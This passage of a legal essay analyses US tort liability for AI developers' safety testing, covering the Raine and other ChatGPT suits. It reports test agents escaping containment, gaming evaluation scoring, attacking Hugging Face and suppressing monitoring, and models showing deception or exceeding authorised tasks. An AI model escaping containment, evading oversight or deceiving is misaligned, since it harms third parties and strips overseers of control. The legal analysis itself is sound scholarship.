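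Plaintiffs would still have to connect the attack to a particular violation. Suppose the developer published its framework three months late but ran every test in it. The delay wouldn't show that the testing was careless. Similarly, in *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), a patient hurt by someone practising medicine without a licence could not win merely by proving the lack of a licence, because that did not show that the treatment was careless. The connection would be much closer if the developer had promised a biological evaluation, skipped it and released a model that helped the attackers.

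Even then, a court might hesitate, because the developer wrote the rule it broke. Negligence per se normally rests on the legislature's judgment about what people should do, and SB 53 leaves much of that judgment to each company. A court could apply the doctrine strictly, since the statute uses the words "comply with", or it could treat the broken promise as one piece of evidence, as many courts do with a company's internal policies. The second approach seems more likely, and it would also avoid punishing companies more severely for promising more tests.

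A plaintiff could also cite *California SB 53* (2025) as general support for a duty of care. The Legislature wrote in the bill that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care in their development and deployment of frontier models" in proportion to foreseeable risks. This statement does not require testing, but it makes it harder for a developer to argue that legislators meant disclosure to replace ordinary care.

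### Can obeying a rule prove care?

Complying with a statute is usually evidence of reasonable care but not a complete defence. Hurwitz and Lu describe statutory rules as a floor, because a careful person sometimes has to do more than the law demands. A developer that followed its published framework could show the jury its test results, but the plaintiff could reply that the framework left out an obvious danger.

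Some states give compliance more weight. Texas presumes that a manufacturer is not liable for a product design that met a mandatory federal safety standard covering the risk that caused the harm. The plaintiff can rebut the presumption by showing that the standard was inadequate to protect the public, or that the manufacturer withheld relevant information from the government.

*Toyota v. Reavis* (2021) arose from a 2016 crash in Dallas, in which a car hit a family's Lexus from behind. The front seats collapsed backwards, and the two children sitting behind their parents suffered serious head injuries. Toyota relied on the presumption because the seats met the federal standard for seat strength. The jury found for the family, and a Texas appeals court accepted that the evidence allowed the jury to find the federal standard inadequate.

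AI developers don't yet benefit from a comparable presumption, because the federal government has no mandatory testing standard for frontier models. If it adopted one, the parties in a case like the epilepsy example would argue about the standard itself. The developer would prove that it had run the official test, and the family would then need evidence that the test was too short to find dangers that appear only after weeks of conversation.

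European rules could also serve as evidence in an American court. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a "minimum standard of practice" that may indicate future global norms. American courts don't have to apply the Code, but Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it. A company that runs a test for the AI Office in Brussels would find it hard to convince a California jury that the same test was impractical.

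### When does federal law override a state claim?

Federal law can also block a state negligence or product liability claim, which lawyers call pre-emption. Congress can pre-empt state claims expressly. Courts can infer pre-emption where a defendant could not obey both federal and state law, where a state claim would obstruct a federal objective, or where federal regulation leaves no room for state law.

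Alexis Geier, the plaintiff in *Geier v. American Honda Motor Co.* (2000), was injured when her 1987 Honda Accord hit a tree. She was wearing her seat belt, but she argued that the car's design was defective because it had no driver's airbag. The federal rule required manufacturers to put airbags or other automatic restraints in only some of their 1987 cars. The Supreme Court rejected her claim 5–4.

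The majority reasoned that the Department of Transportation had deliberately chosen to introduce a mix of devices gradually, which would give manufacturers time to improve the technology and help the public accept it. A state rule requiring an airbag in every such car would have obstructed that plan. The federal statute said that complying with a safety standard did not exempt anyone from common-law liability, but the majority held that this clause did not save claims that conflicted with the standard's purpose.

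Pre-emption could work the same way for AI. Suppose a federal agency approved three methods of testing for biological risk and let developers choose among them, so that it could learn which worked best. A plaintiff who argued that reasonable care required the second method might lose, because the claim would undermine the agency's decision to keep all three in use. If the agency had only set a minimum, a claim that the developer should have done more would be more likely to succeed.

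A federal decision not to regulate usually doesn't block a state tort claim. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the Supreme Court allowed a claim over a boat motor without a propeller guard, even though the Coast Guard had considered requiring guards and declined. AI developers are in a similar position today, since no federal standard conflicts with a claim that they should have tested more. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on many state AI rules, but the Senate removed it.

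### Safe harbours, enacted and proposed

A safe harbour gives a company more protection than ordinary compliance does. Ohio has had one for data breaches since 2018. A company whose security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as NIST's cybersecurity framework, has a defence to a tort claim that poor security caused the breach. Texas has a narrower safe harbour for AI, in force since January 2026. It can protect a company that discovers its own violation of the state's AI law through red-teaming, or through an internal review while substantially following NIST's generative AI guidance. This defence applies to penalties sought by the state, not to lawsuits by injured people.

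The most detailed proposal for frontier developers is *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the policy researcher Dean Ball. Under his proposal, a government commission would license several private bodies, each with its own safety standards. Developers could choose to join one, which would certify them and audit them every year. In return, developers would be immune from tort claims over harm caused by other people's misuse of their models. A developer would lose this protection if it acted recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence, or if the private body revoked its certificate. The commission could revoke a private body's licence, for example for ignoring violations.

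Ball compares AI to electricity and the telephone network. Someone defrauded over the phone can't sue the phone company, because otherwise the provider of a technology with so many uses would be responsible for much of what people do. He also worries that judges and juries with no expertise will set the first real testing standards, in whichever cases happen to reach court. One weakness of the comparison is that a frontier model might teach a novice to make a weapon, whereas a phone company doesn't make a fraudster more skilful. The model's developer can also test for that risk before release.

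The plan covers misuse, and Ball accepts that a developer could be liable if its own model escaped a test environment and defrauded people. The woman with epilepsy did not misuse her chatbot, so her family's claim would probably survive. The victims of a cyberattack by a user would lose their claims unless the developer's conduct was at least grossly negligent. Market pressure also protects these victims least, because they are strangers to the developer.

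| Safe harbour | What the company must do | What it is protected from | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio data-breach law | Follow a recognised cybersecurity framework | Tort claims after a data breach | In force |
| Texas AI law | Find its own violation by approved means | State penalties | In force |
| California SB 813 | Comply with third-party standards | Liability claims | Proposed in 2025 |
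| Ball's plan | Obtain certification and pass yearly audits | Tort claims over misuse by others | Proposed in 2025 |
| Federal RISE Act | Publish technical documentation and known limitations | Civil claims over errors when professionals use the AI | Introduced in 2025 |

Other bills in Congress would increase developers' legal exposure. The AI LEAD Act, introduced in 2025, would create a federal product liability claim for harm caused by AI systems. Mills reports that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act on 24 September 2026. It would set up a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce and allow civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. A violation lasting 30 days could cost $7.5 million, compared with California's maximum of $1 million. Bills that have not passed will expire when the current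 Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

### Do safe harbours freeze weak tests into law?

The main objection to a safe harbour is that it can protect an outdated test. Suppose a statute protects any developer that runs a named evaluation, which catches 30% of dangerous faults. Researchers then publish an evaluation that catches 80% but costs $5 million more. For a model with $20 million of expected harm, the better test prevents another $10 million. A developer that omits it is negligent under the Hand formula, but the statute still protects the developer if it runs the old test, so it has no legal reason to pay for the new one.

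This problem is worse for AI than for most products, because new models can make a benchmark useless within months, while a legislature may take years to amend a statute. AI Frontiers also warns of "accountability theatre", in which companies produce paperwork without making anything safer. A safe harbour based on documents would be especially vulnerable to this.

Supporters reply that a statute can refer to a standard that someone else keeps up to date instead of naming a test. Ohio gives companies a year to conform after a recognised security framework changes, and the European Code uses "state of the art" so that its requirements can change as the science advances. Ball expects competition to lead private bodies to experiment with new standards and automated ways of checking them. But developers would choose which body certifies them, and some might prefer the one with the easiest tests.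 Ball's answer is the commission's power to revoke licences, which would work only if the commission could tell a good test from a bad one.

A moving standard also gives developers less of the certainty that makes a safe harbour attractive, because a company that must always use the latest methods can still end up in court over whether it did. One compromise would be a presumption like the one in *Reavis*. It would favour a developer that ran the recognised test, but an injured person could overcome it by proving that the test was inadequate and a better one was available.

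## How have the lawsuits against AI developers treated safety testing?

No court is known to have ruled on whether an AI developer tested a model well enough. The lawsuits so far consist mostly of allegations and denials, with a few early rulings on other questions. Families accuse OpenAI of testing ChatGPT too little. Eight state attorneys general accuse it of calling its products safe without good grounds, and California accuses it of running dangerous tests.

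| Case | Central allegation | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| *Raine* and the other coordinated ChatGPT cases, California state court | OpenAI released ChatGPT without reasonable safety testing | A judge began planning the litigation in July 2026 |
| *Lyons v. OpenAI*, federal court in California | ChatGPT contributed to a killing and a suicide | The judge refused to pause or dismiss the case in April 2026 |
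| *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, federal court in Florida | A company recklessly released a chatbot to teenagers | Reportedly settled |
| Suits by eight state attorneys general | OpenAI's claims of safety were deceptive | Filed on 14 October 2026 |
| *People v. OpenAI*, California state court | OpenAI tested dangerous models without containing them | Filed on 16 November 2026 |

### What the Raine family alleges

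Adam Raine was 16 when he died in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) includes strict liability and negligence claims over ChatGPT's design and warnings.

The complaint alleges that Altman learned in spring 2024 that Google would present a new model on 14 May, and moved the launch of GPT-4o, the model Adam later used, to 13 May. It says OpenAI then cut months of planned safety evaluation to one week, and that Altman overruled staff who wanted more time for red-teaming. The complaint attributes the one-week figure to "reports", so the family will need company records or witnesses to prove it. *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) repeats the allegation, but this adds no evidence if both complaints rely on the same press coverage.

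Even if the family proves that OpenAI rushed, it still has to show that the missing tests would have covered self-harm, or that a careful developer would have tested for it anyway. Some of the complaint's evidence comes from the company's preparedness team, which evaluates catastrophic risks such as biological weapons, and another month of that testing would not have revealed how the model talks to a suicidal teenager.

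A second allegation, about the design of OpenAI's tests, is more useful to the family. OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5 also gave scores for GPT-4o. According to the complaint, GPT-4o scored 100% on self-harm instructions when testers sent it a single prompt, but 73.5% in conversations with several exchanges. The family infers that OpenAI originally tested GPT-4o almost entirely with single prompts, even though it had designed the model for long conversations.

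If the model failed 26.5% of such conversations when OpenAI released it, a very small test would have exposed the problem. The chance of at least one failure in ten independent conversations is

1 − 0.735¹⁰ ≈ 95%.

OpenAI would struggle to argue that ten test conversations were too expensive. The epilepsy example was much harder for the plaintiff because the fault appeared in only one in 100,000 long conversations.

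OpenAI could reply that the later test used harder questions as well as longer conversations, so length may not explain the whole drop. OpenAI also changed GPT-4o several times after launching it in May 2024, so a score published in August 2025 may not describe the original model. The family would then need older evidence that developers knew safeguards could weaken as a conversation went on. It should be easier to prove that the test was feasible, since testers only had to continue the conversation.

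The complaint also relies on what OpenAI's software recorded after release. The software allegedly flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but never stopped a conversation. The last photograph he uploaded, on the day he died, scored 0% for self-harm risk. The complaint contrasts this with OpenAI's documentation, which it says reports up to 99.8% accuracy in detecting self-harm content.

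A jury could not tell from that accuracy figure how many dangerous messages the software catches. If one message in 1,000 concerns self-harm, software that flags nothing is 99.9% accurate. The family needs the software's sensitivity, the share of self-harm messages it flags, preferably measured on long conversations like Adam's.

The family argues in its complaint that OpenAI already had the means to make a safer design, because ChatGPT refuses requests for copyrighted song lyrics and books and could have ended conversations about suicide in the same way. In *Boatland*, the dealer could argue that kill switches were not yet available, but OpenAI was already using the technology. OpenAI's better argument is that a suicidal user might be worse off if the chatbot stops replying, whereas a user who can't get song lyrics loses very little.

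### OpenAI's answer

In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI says that GPT-4o passed state-of-the-art testing on users' mental health, which is an argument that the company took reasonable care. The strength of that argument depends partly on whether "state of the art" means the tests that other chatbot companies ran or the best scientific methods available in May 2024. The second meaning would make for a much stronger defence, but OpenAI would have to show that its tests were that good.

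The family's lawyers will want to know how long the test conversations lasted, whether the simulated users were teenagers, how many conversations the model failed, and what OpenAI did about the failures. They will also need to know what counted as a pass. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. The complaint alleges that the chatbot sometimes added crisis resources to replies that also gave him detailed information about suicide methods. A test that passes any reply containing crisis resources would count those replies as safe.

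Much of OpenAI's answer is about causation rather than testing. It says the full chat history shows that ChatGPT did not cause Adam's death, and that he told the chatbot he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using it. If a jury accepts this, the negligence claim fails even if the testing was poor. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) adds that the complaint quoted selectively from his chats and that the company gave the court the transcripts under seal.

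OpenAI also argues that Adam misused ChatGPT. The news report *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide* quotes the filing as blaming, among other things, his "unforeseeable use" of the product. The company's terms forbid anyone under 18 to use ChatGPT without a parent's consent. The claim that his use was unforeseeable is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's argument about testing, because if the company tested how GPT-4o responds to people in distress, it must have foreseen that such people would use it. The complaint also says that ChatGPT's memory had recorded that Adam was 16.

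The family could lose the argument about testing and still win under strict liability, since careful testing is not a defense to a claim that the design was less safe than consumers expect. California's other test for a design defect is whether the design's risks outweigh its benefits. Once a plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the defendant has to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. OpenAI's evaluations would be relevant under this test, and any gaps in them would hurt the company more than the family.

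### The coordinated cases in San Francisco

*Raine* is now part of Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding 5431. California uses such proceedings to put similar cases before one judge. The plaintiffs who requested coordination in November 2025 described eight cases, all alleging that OpenAI released ChatGPT without reasonable safety testing. OpenAI supported the request, but the Raines opposed it.

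The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (3 February 2026) coordinated twelve cases and paused them until a trial judge took over. The proceedings are in San Francisco, according to *Case Update* by the Tech Justice Law Project, which represents some of the plaintiffs. About two dozen suits were pending by a hearing on 24 July, and lawyers told the judge that the number could soon reach 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). The judge was only beginning to plan the litigation, which could last for years.

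Many of the cases concern the same model, so the parties can argue about its test records once instead of dozens of times. A ruling that the plaintiffs' expert may criticise those tests would help many families, though not all equally, because their injuries differ. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) describes some claims that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and others that it endorsed suicidal thoughts. Evidence that OpenAI tested poorly for self-harm instructions would do little to help a plaintiff who says the chatbot convinced him of a conspiracy.

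### Lyons and the federal court

*Lyons v. OpenAI*, a federal case, concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. The executor of Adams's estate is suing in state court, in one of the twelve coordinated cases. Courthouse News reports that in March 2026 OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss or pause *Lyons* because of the state case.

On 13 April, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to halt a federal wrongful death suit against OpenAI over its chatbot's role because he did not think the state case would resolve every claim (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). He wrote that federal courts frequently hear negligence and product liability questions, "especially about new technology", according to the law firm Hagens Berman. The ruling does not address whether OpenAI was careless.

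*Lyons* could still produce the first important ruling on evidence about chatbot testing. The federal court would apply Rule 702 and the *Daubert* factors to expert testimony, while the San Francisco court would apply California's rules, so an expert on long-conversation tests could be allowed to testify in one court but not the other.

### What the Garcia ruling decided

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in October 2024, after her teenage son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide after using the company's chatbots. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let nearly all of the case go ahead. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that she dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

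According to George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), the ruling's main point is that the chatbot may be a product, and not merely a service or a form of expression. The defendants had also argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output as speech. Futurism reports that Conway replied that they had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". If she had accepted their argument, the case might have ended before anyone examined how the company tested its product.

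Google denied creating, designing or managing the app, but it remained a defendant because Garcia alleged that it had substantially participated in integrating its models into the chatbot. A company that supplies a model may therefore have to defend its own testing even if another company sells the chatbot.

A judge deciding a motion to dismiss assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. Conway therefore did not decide whether Character Technologies had tested its chatbot properly or whether the chatbot caused Setzer's death. In January 2026, news organisations reported that the company and Google had agreed to settle with Garcia and other families on undisclosed terms. No later ruling on duty, breach or expert evidence is known in *Garcia*, *Lyons* or the San Francisco cases.

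### When a safety claim becomes the wrong

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that they share the same lawyers and that large passages of their complaints are identical. Florida's attorney general had already sued in June, in *Office of the Attorney General v. OpenAI Global, LLC* (2026), so nine state courts will consider many of the same claims.

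The states mainly allege that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when it had no good basis for saying so. They say the company released one model after another with insufficient safety testing, despite warnings from whistleblowers. They also object to OpenAI calling ChatGPT trustworthy and reliable, and to its claiming age ratings of 12+ and 13+ for its app. OpenAI has replied that it has built protections for different age groups and wants to work with the states on industry-wide policies.

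In a deception case, the court compares what a company said with what was true. The state generally does not have to prove that a particular person relied on the statement and was hurt. Test results therefore matter differently than in *Raine*, because they help show whether the company had grounds for its claims.

Suppose a company tells parents that its chatbot "handles self-harm safely" and cites an accurate score of 100% on single prompts. The statement could still mislead parents if the company knows that the chatbot scores 73.5% in longer conversations, which is how teenagers use it. The company would be in a better position if it had published both scores and explained the difference. It might also defend a vaguer word such as "trustworthy" as ordinary advertising that no one takes as a factual promise.

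Iowa's complaint goes further than the others by including a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. A month later, California centred its case on the danger of such testing.

### California's case against the tests themselves

In July 2026 OpenAI was evaluating the hacking abilities of experimental models in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. AI agents running on those models escaped and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July and said the agents had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. METR, which investigated independently, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored.

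California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on 16 November. California Attorney General's *The People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation* describes the attack as lasting about two and a half days and calls it "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI:

- knew its models could carry out cyberattacks and behave unpredictably, but deliberately removed or left out safeguards while testing them;
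- missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped and were misusing other companies' resources;
- learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it, days later;
- failed to follow its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its containment was inadequate.

The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's agents attacked code databases, public information websites and foreign governments' health databases, and gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. It says the company admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents.

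The complaint's introduction does not give the total number of tests, so readers cannot tell from the 80 incidents how often tests go wrong. Eighty incidents would be a rate of one in 125 if there were 10,000 tests, but one in 125,000 if there were 10 million. The incidents may also range from a brief, harmless internet connection to a serious attack. But even a very low rate could be unacceptable if a single escape can do as much damage as the one in July.

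Bonta sued under California's unfair competition law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and for public nuisance, a substantial and unreasonable interference with rights that the public shares. Traditional examples of a nuisance are a blocked road and a polluted river. He did not bring a negligence claim. Negligence law mainly compensates people who have been hurt, whereas the state can ask a court to stop a nuisance before it injures anyone else.

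Internal policies also have a different role here than in negligence cases, where courts disagree about whether a company's own policies are evidence of reasonable care. OpenAI had told the public that it tested models in secure environments and monitored them. If it broke internal policies meant to keep those promises, the state can cite the violations to argue that the statements were misleading, without proving that other careful developers had similar policies.

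The nuisance claim is closer to an argument about reasonable care. A court decides whether an interference is unreasonable by weighing the harm against the usefulness of the conduct. OpenAI's tests were useful, since a developer can't learn how well a model hacks without letting it try. Removing the safeguards for a test can also be good practice, as it is under the European Code. The state therefore has a better argument that OpenAI should have contained and watched the models properly than that it should have left the safeguards on.

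The earlier Hand-formula example shows why containment matters. The extra testing cost $5 million and prevented $8 million of expected harm, so it was worth doing. Suppose the test has a 1% chance of causing an escape that does $400 million of damage. This raises the expected cost by $4 million to $9 million, and the test is no longer worthwhile. If better containment costs $1 million and cuts the chance of an escape to 0.1%, the total falls to $6.4 million, so a careful developer would pay for the containment and run the test.

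Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up the profits from those practices, and pay civil penalties, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). The complaint cites OpenAI's report in early October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single out the company for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions or goals. He also said the company had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office.

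The point about other laboratories could help OpenAI argue that the problem is hard to solve. It could also help the state, because it is hard to call a danger unforeseeable when every major laboratory has identified it. If OpenAI missed weeks of warning signs, as the state alleges, other companies' difficulties with their own agents would not excuse that.

### What early settlements do to precedent

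*Garcia* settled, as most civil cases do, before an appeals court could review whether a chatbot is a product or a jury could hear evidence about how the company had tested its chatbot. The case left an opinion from one trial judge, which other courts may find persuasive but do not have to follow.

A developer that faces many similar suits has a particular reason to settle the strongest ones. Suppose it faces 50, and the first one to reach trial will change what the other 49 are worth. A loss adds $1 million to the value of each, and a win takes away $1 million. If the developer has an 80% chance of losing the first trial, the expected effect on the other cases is

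(0.8 − 0.2) × 49 × $1 million ≈ $29 million.

The developer should therefore be willing to pay that family up to $29 million more than the case would be worth on its own. If it has only a 20% chance of losing, it gains by going to trial instead. Judges and juries would then see mostly the plaintiffs' weaker cases, and their decisions could make the industry's testing look better than it was.

Families have little reason to refuse such a settlement offer just to set a precedent, which would mainly benefit other people, though some may want a public trial. The San Francisco court could also rule on expert testimony or on OpenAI's duty of care before the main cases settle, and those rulings would affect the other coordinated cases.

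State attorneys general have more reason to seek a public ruling, but they settle too. Bernard and Hendrix see the October suits as following the approach the states used against Meta, which settled in August 2026. A settlement with OpenAI could require it to test long conversations or isolate its agents more securely. It would not establish that the law had already required either precaution. But once OpenAI was taking these precautions, a plaintiff suing another developer could cite that as proof that they were practical.

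## Do immature methods protect developers or expose them?

Immature testing methods protect a developer against the claim that it skipped a test, because the victim can rarely prove that an unreliable test would have prevented the harm. They also expose the developer to the claim that it was careless to release a model whose dangers nobody could measure. Law professors Gabriel Weil and Ketan Ramakrishnan disagree about whether that claim can succeed. Ramakrishnan is one of the two reporters for the American Law Institute's project on AI liability, so his view may carry extra weight with judges.

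### Weil's argument that negligence is not enough

Weil (2025) points out in *The case for AI liability* that courts usually ask narrow questions about care. If an SUV driver hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was drunk, speeding or texting, not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether the driver should have bought a lighter car. Weil expects courts to treat AI companies the same way, asking whether a company followed well-established safety practices but not whether anyone should have built such a model with so little knowledge of how to make it safe.

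Weil went further in a July 2026 manuscript, *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms*, which Ramakrishnan quotes. Weil argues that some failures come from emergent behaviour that current science can't predict or prevent. In those cases there is "no reasonable precaution that a court can say should have been taken," so the developer owes nothing and the victim bears the loss. Under strict liability the developer would pay, and so would have to weigh the whole risk before releasing the model. In October, Weil again argued for changing the law in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026).

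### Can it be careless to release a model at all?

Ramakrishnan replies that a jury can also judge the decision to release a model. If a large risk remains after all the testing anyone could do, a careful company might not release the model.

He relies partly on *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), a Pennsylvania case about a woman who died after taking the diet drug Redux. The state's Supreme Court described a drug company's duty as a continuum that runs from warning of a danger, to warning more strongly, to no longer selling the drug. A company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use.

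*Lance* shows that selling a product can be negligent, but its test would be hard to meet for a general-purpose AI model, which millions of people may use safely. The case also concerned a danger that the company allegedly knew or should have known about, while Weil worries about dangers nobody has identified. The decision therefore doesn't settle how much unexplained risk would make selling a product negligent.

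Ramakrishnan also cites *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), an English case about a woman hit by a cricket ball outside the ground. Lord Reid said that if people can't play cricket somewhere without creating a substantial risk, they shouldn't play there at all. But the woman lost, because batsmen had so rarely hit a ball that far. Someone harmed by an AI model would likewise have to prove that the risk was substantial, which is difficult when the tests are poor.

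Suppose that waiting six months would cost a developer and its users $50 million, and would cut the chance of a $2 billion harm to 1%. If the chance today is 3%, waiting prevents $40 million of expected harm, so releasing the model now is reasonable. But if it is 5%, waiting prevents $80 million, and releasing now is negligent. Today's evaluations can't reliably distinguish 3% from 5%, which makes negligence hard for the plaintiff, who has the burden of proof, to establish.

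A judge could also stop the claim before it reached a jury. The Restatement's commentary says that when a plaintiff argues that merely making a product is negligent, a court may decide that the maker had no duty. Ramakrishnan doubts that many judges would rule that way if a model stole something or encouraged a child to kill himself. He argues that society accepts the ordinary risks of driving but has not accepted the release of AI systems that might behave dangerously in ways nobody can predict. A developer whose defense was that it had no way to reduce such a risk would invite punitive damages.

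Ramakrishnan found no case in which a developer had pleaded that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. The developers all said they had taken reasonable precautions. This is only modest evidence for his view, because most of the suits are about chatbots and vulnerable users. The companies had good reason to foresee that danger, so unpredictability would have been a weak defence. A developer sued over a strange new behaviour might well try that defence. A 2025 California statute, Assembly Bill 316, bars defendants from using an AI system's autonomy as a defence, though it does not appear to stop them from arguing that they were careful.

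Weil's argument depends on judges keeping the release decision out of the case and on no other precaution having been available. The second premise is weaker, because a developer can limit the damage from behaviour it didn't predict, for example by restricting which accounts an agent can open or by releasing it to a few customers first. Ramakrishnan's argument depends on judges letting juries consider the release and on plaintiffs being able to prove a substantial risk, which they may do if the developer's earlier models had already misbehaved. Where a failure is the first of its kind, Weil is probably right that the victim will recover nothing in negligence.

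### Would the missing test have prevented the harm?

Causation is fairly easy to prove if the careless act was releasing the model, because an unreleased model could not have hurt the developer's users. It is much harder to prove if the careless act was a failure to test. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the test would have found the fault, an 80% chance that the developer would then have acted, and an 80% chance that its action would have prevented the harm. The chance of all three is only about 38%. The plaintiff loses because they must show that testing would more likely than not have prevented the harm, and it isn't enough that each step was more likely than not.

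A developer can therefore be negligent and still escape liability. In the earlier Hand-formula example, reasonable care required any test that caught at least 25% of dangerous faults. If a test catches 40%, skipping it is negligent, but in any one case the test would probably have missed the fault. If courts applied the ordinary rule strictly, every victim could lose, although the test would have prevented up to 40% of the injuries.

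Courts have often relaxed the rule in situations like this, as Judge Guido Calabresi did in *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998). Because of a prescription error at a naval hospital, Patricia Zuchowicz took twice the maximum recommended dose of the drug Danocril. She developed a fatal lung disease, and her husband had to show that the overdose, and not merely the drug, had caused it. Calabresi allowed that inference because the risk of side effects is what makes an overdose negligent.

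The same reasoning could help a family whose son died after a chatbot encouraged him to kill himself, if the developer had skipped its self-harm tests. It would help much less if the skipped test was for biological weapons or caught only 5% of faults, because skipping it would barely have raised the risk of his death.

Two other cases that Ramakrishnan cites involve precautions that might have failed. In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a ship's captain did not turn back for a missing sailor whom nobody had seen for more than five hours. A search might well have come too late, but the shipowner still had to pay full damages. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and son drowned in a motel pool that had no lifeguard. There were no witnesses, and California's Supreme Court made the motel prove that its failings had not caused the deaths, partly because a lifeguard would have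 seen what happened.

A skipped test also leaves a gap in the evidence, but if the developer has kept the model, the plaintiff's expert can run the test later and see whether it reveals the fault. The plaintiff then has to prove what the developer would have done about the fault.

Because it is hard to prove what someone would have done, many courts in failure-to-warn cases presume that the victim would have obeyed a proper warning. This is called the heeding presumption. A court could similarly presume that a developer would have acted on a bad test result. No known court has done so, and a plaintiff would want evidence that developers do change their plans after bad results.

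### What the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra shows

Reuters reported on 28 September 2026, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the problems included deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

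At least one leading developer, OpenAI, has withheld a finished model because of how it behaved in tests. A plaintiff suing OpenAI over a later model could use this to argue that the company would have acted on a bad test result. The decision also weakens Weil's premise that no precaution exists, because OpenAI could hold the model back without fully understanding its behaviour. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers did not wait long, but the cost of the delay to OpenAI is unknown.

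One shelved model can't show how often test results change releases, especially since companies have little reason to publicise the models they released despite poor results. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 even though the company's interpretability work suggested that the model's ordinary scores were somewhat too good, and nobody outside the company can say what result would have stopped the release.

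The Raine family would also have trouble using the decision to show what OpenAI would have done when it launched GPT-4o in May 2024. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra two months after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and has since said that stricter requirements are slowing its releases. Its standards may have been much lower two years earlier.

### Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities

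American law already imposes strict liability for a few activities, such as blasting with dynamite. Section 20 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Liability for Physical and Emotional Harm* defines an activity as abnormally dangerous if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common usage.

If a developer's expert testifies that no test or safeguard could have removed the risk, that defeats a claim that the developer should have tested more, but it also helps the plaintiff prove the first condition of section 20. *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds* (Henson, 2024) argues that strict liability suits AI partly because its creators admit that they don't know what it can do. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026), written after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging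 Face, compares advanced models to dynamite. Careful blasting can still send debris somewhere unexpected, and guardrails can't fully remove the danger from a model that is good at hacking.

A developer could defeat both claims by proving that the danger was unforeseeable, because section 20 covers only foreseeable risks. To use section 20, Weil therefore has to argue that the general danger was foreseeable, even if the particular behaviour wasn't. A jury that agreed would already have much of what it needed to find the release careless, so in many cases the two professors' theories would rely on the same evidence.

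The common-usage condition is a bigger obstacle. Ramakrishnan expects it to become harder to meet as more companies, including some outside the United States, develop models with dangerous abilities. Whether it is met depends largely on how a court describes the activity. Only a few companies train frontier models, but the Restatement's commentary treats supplying electricity as common because the wires reach most homes, even if one company owns them. A popular chatbot similarly reaches many people, whereas testing a model's hacking abilities with its safeguards removed is an uncommon activity, like blasting.

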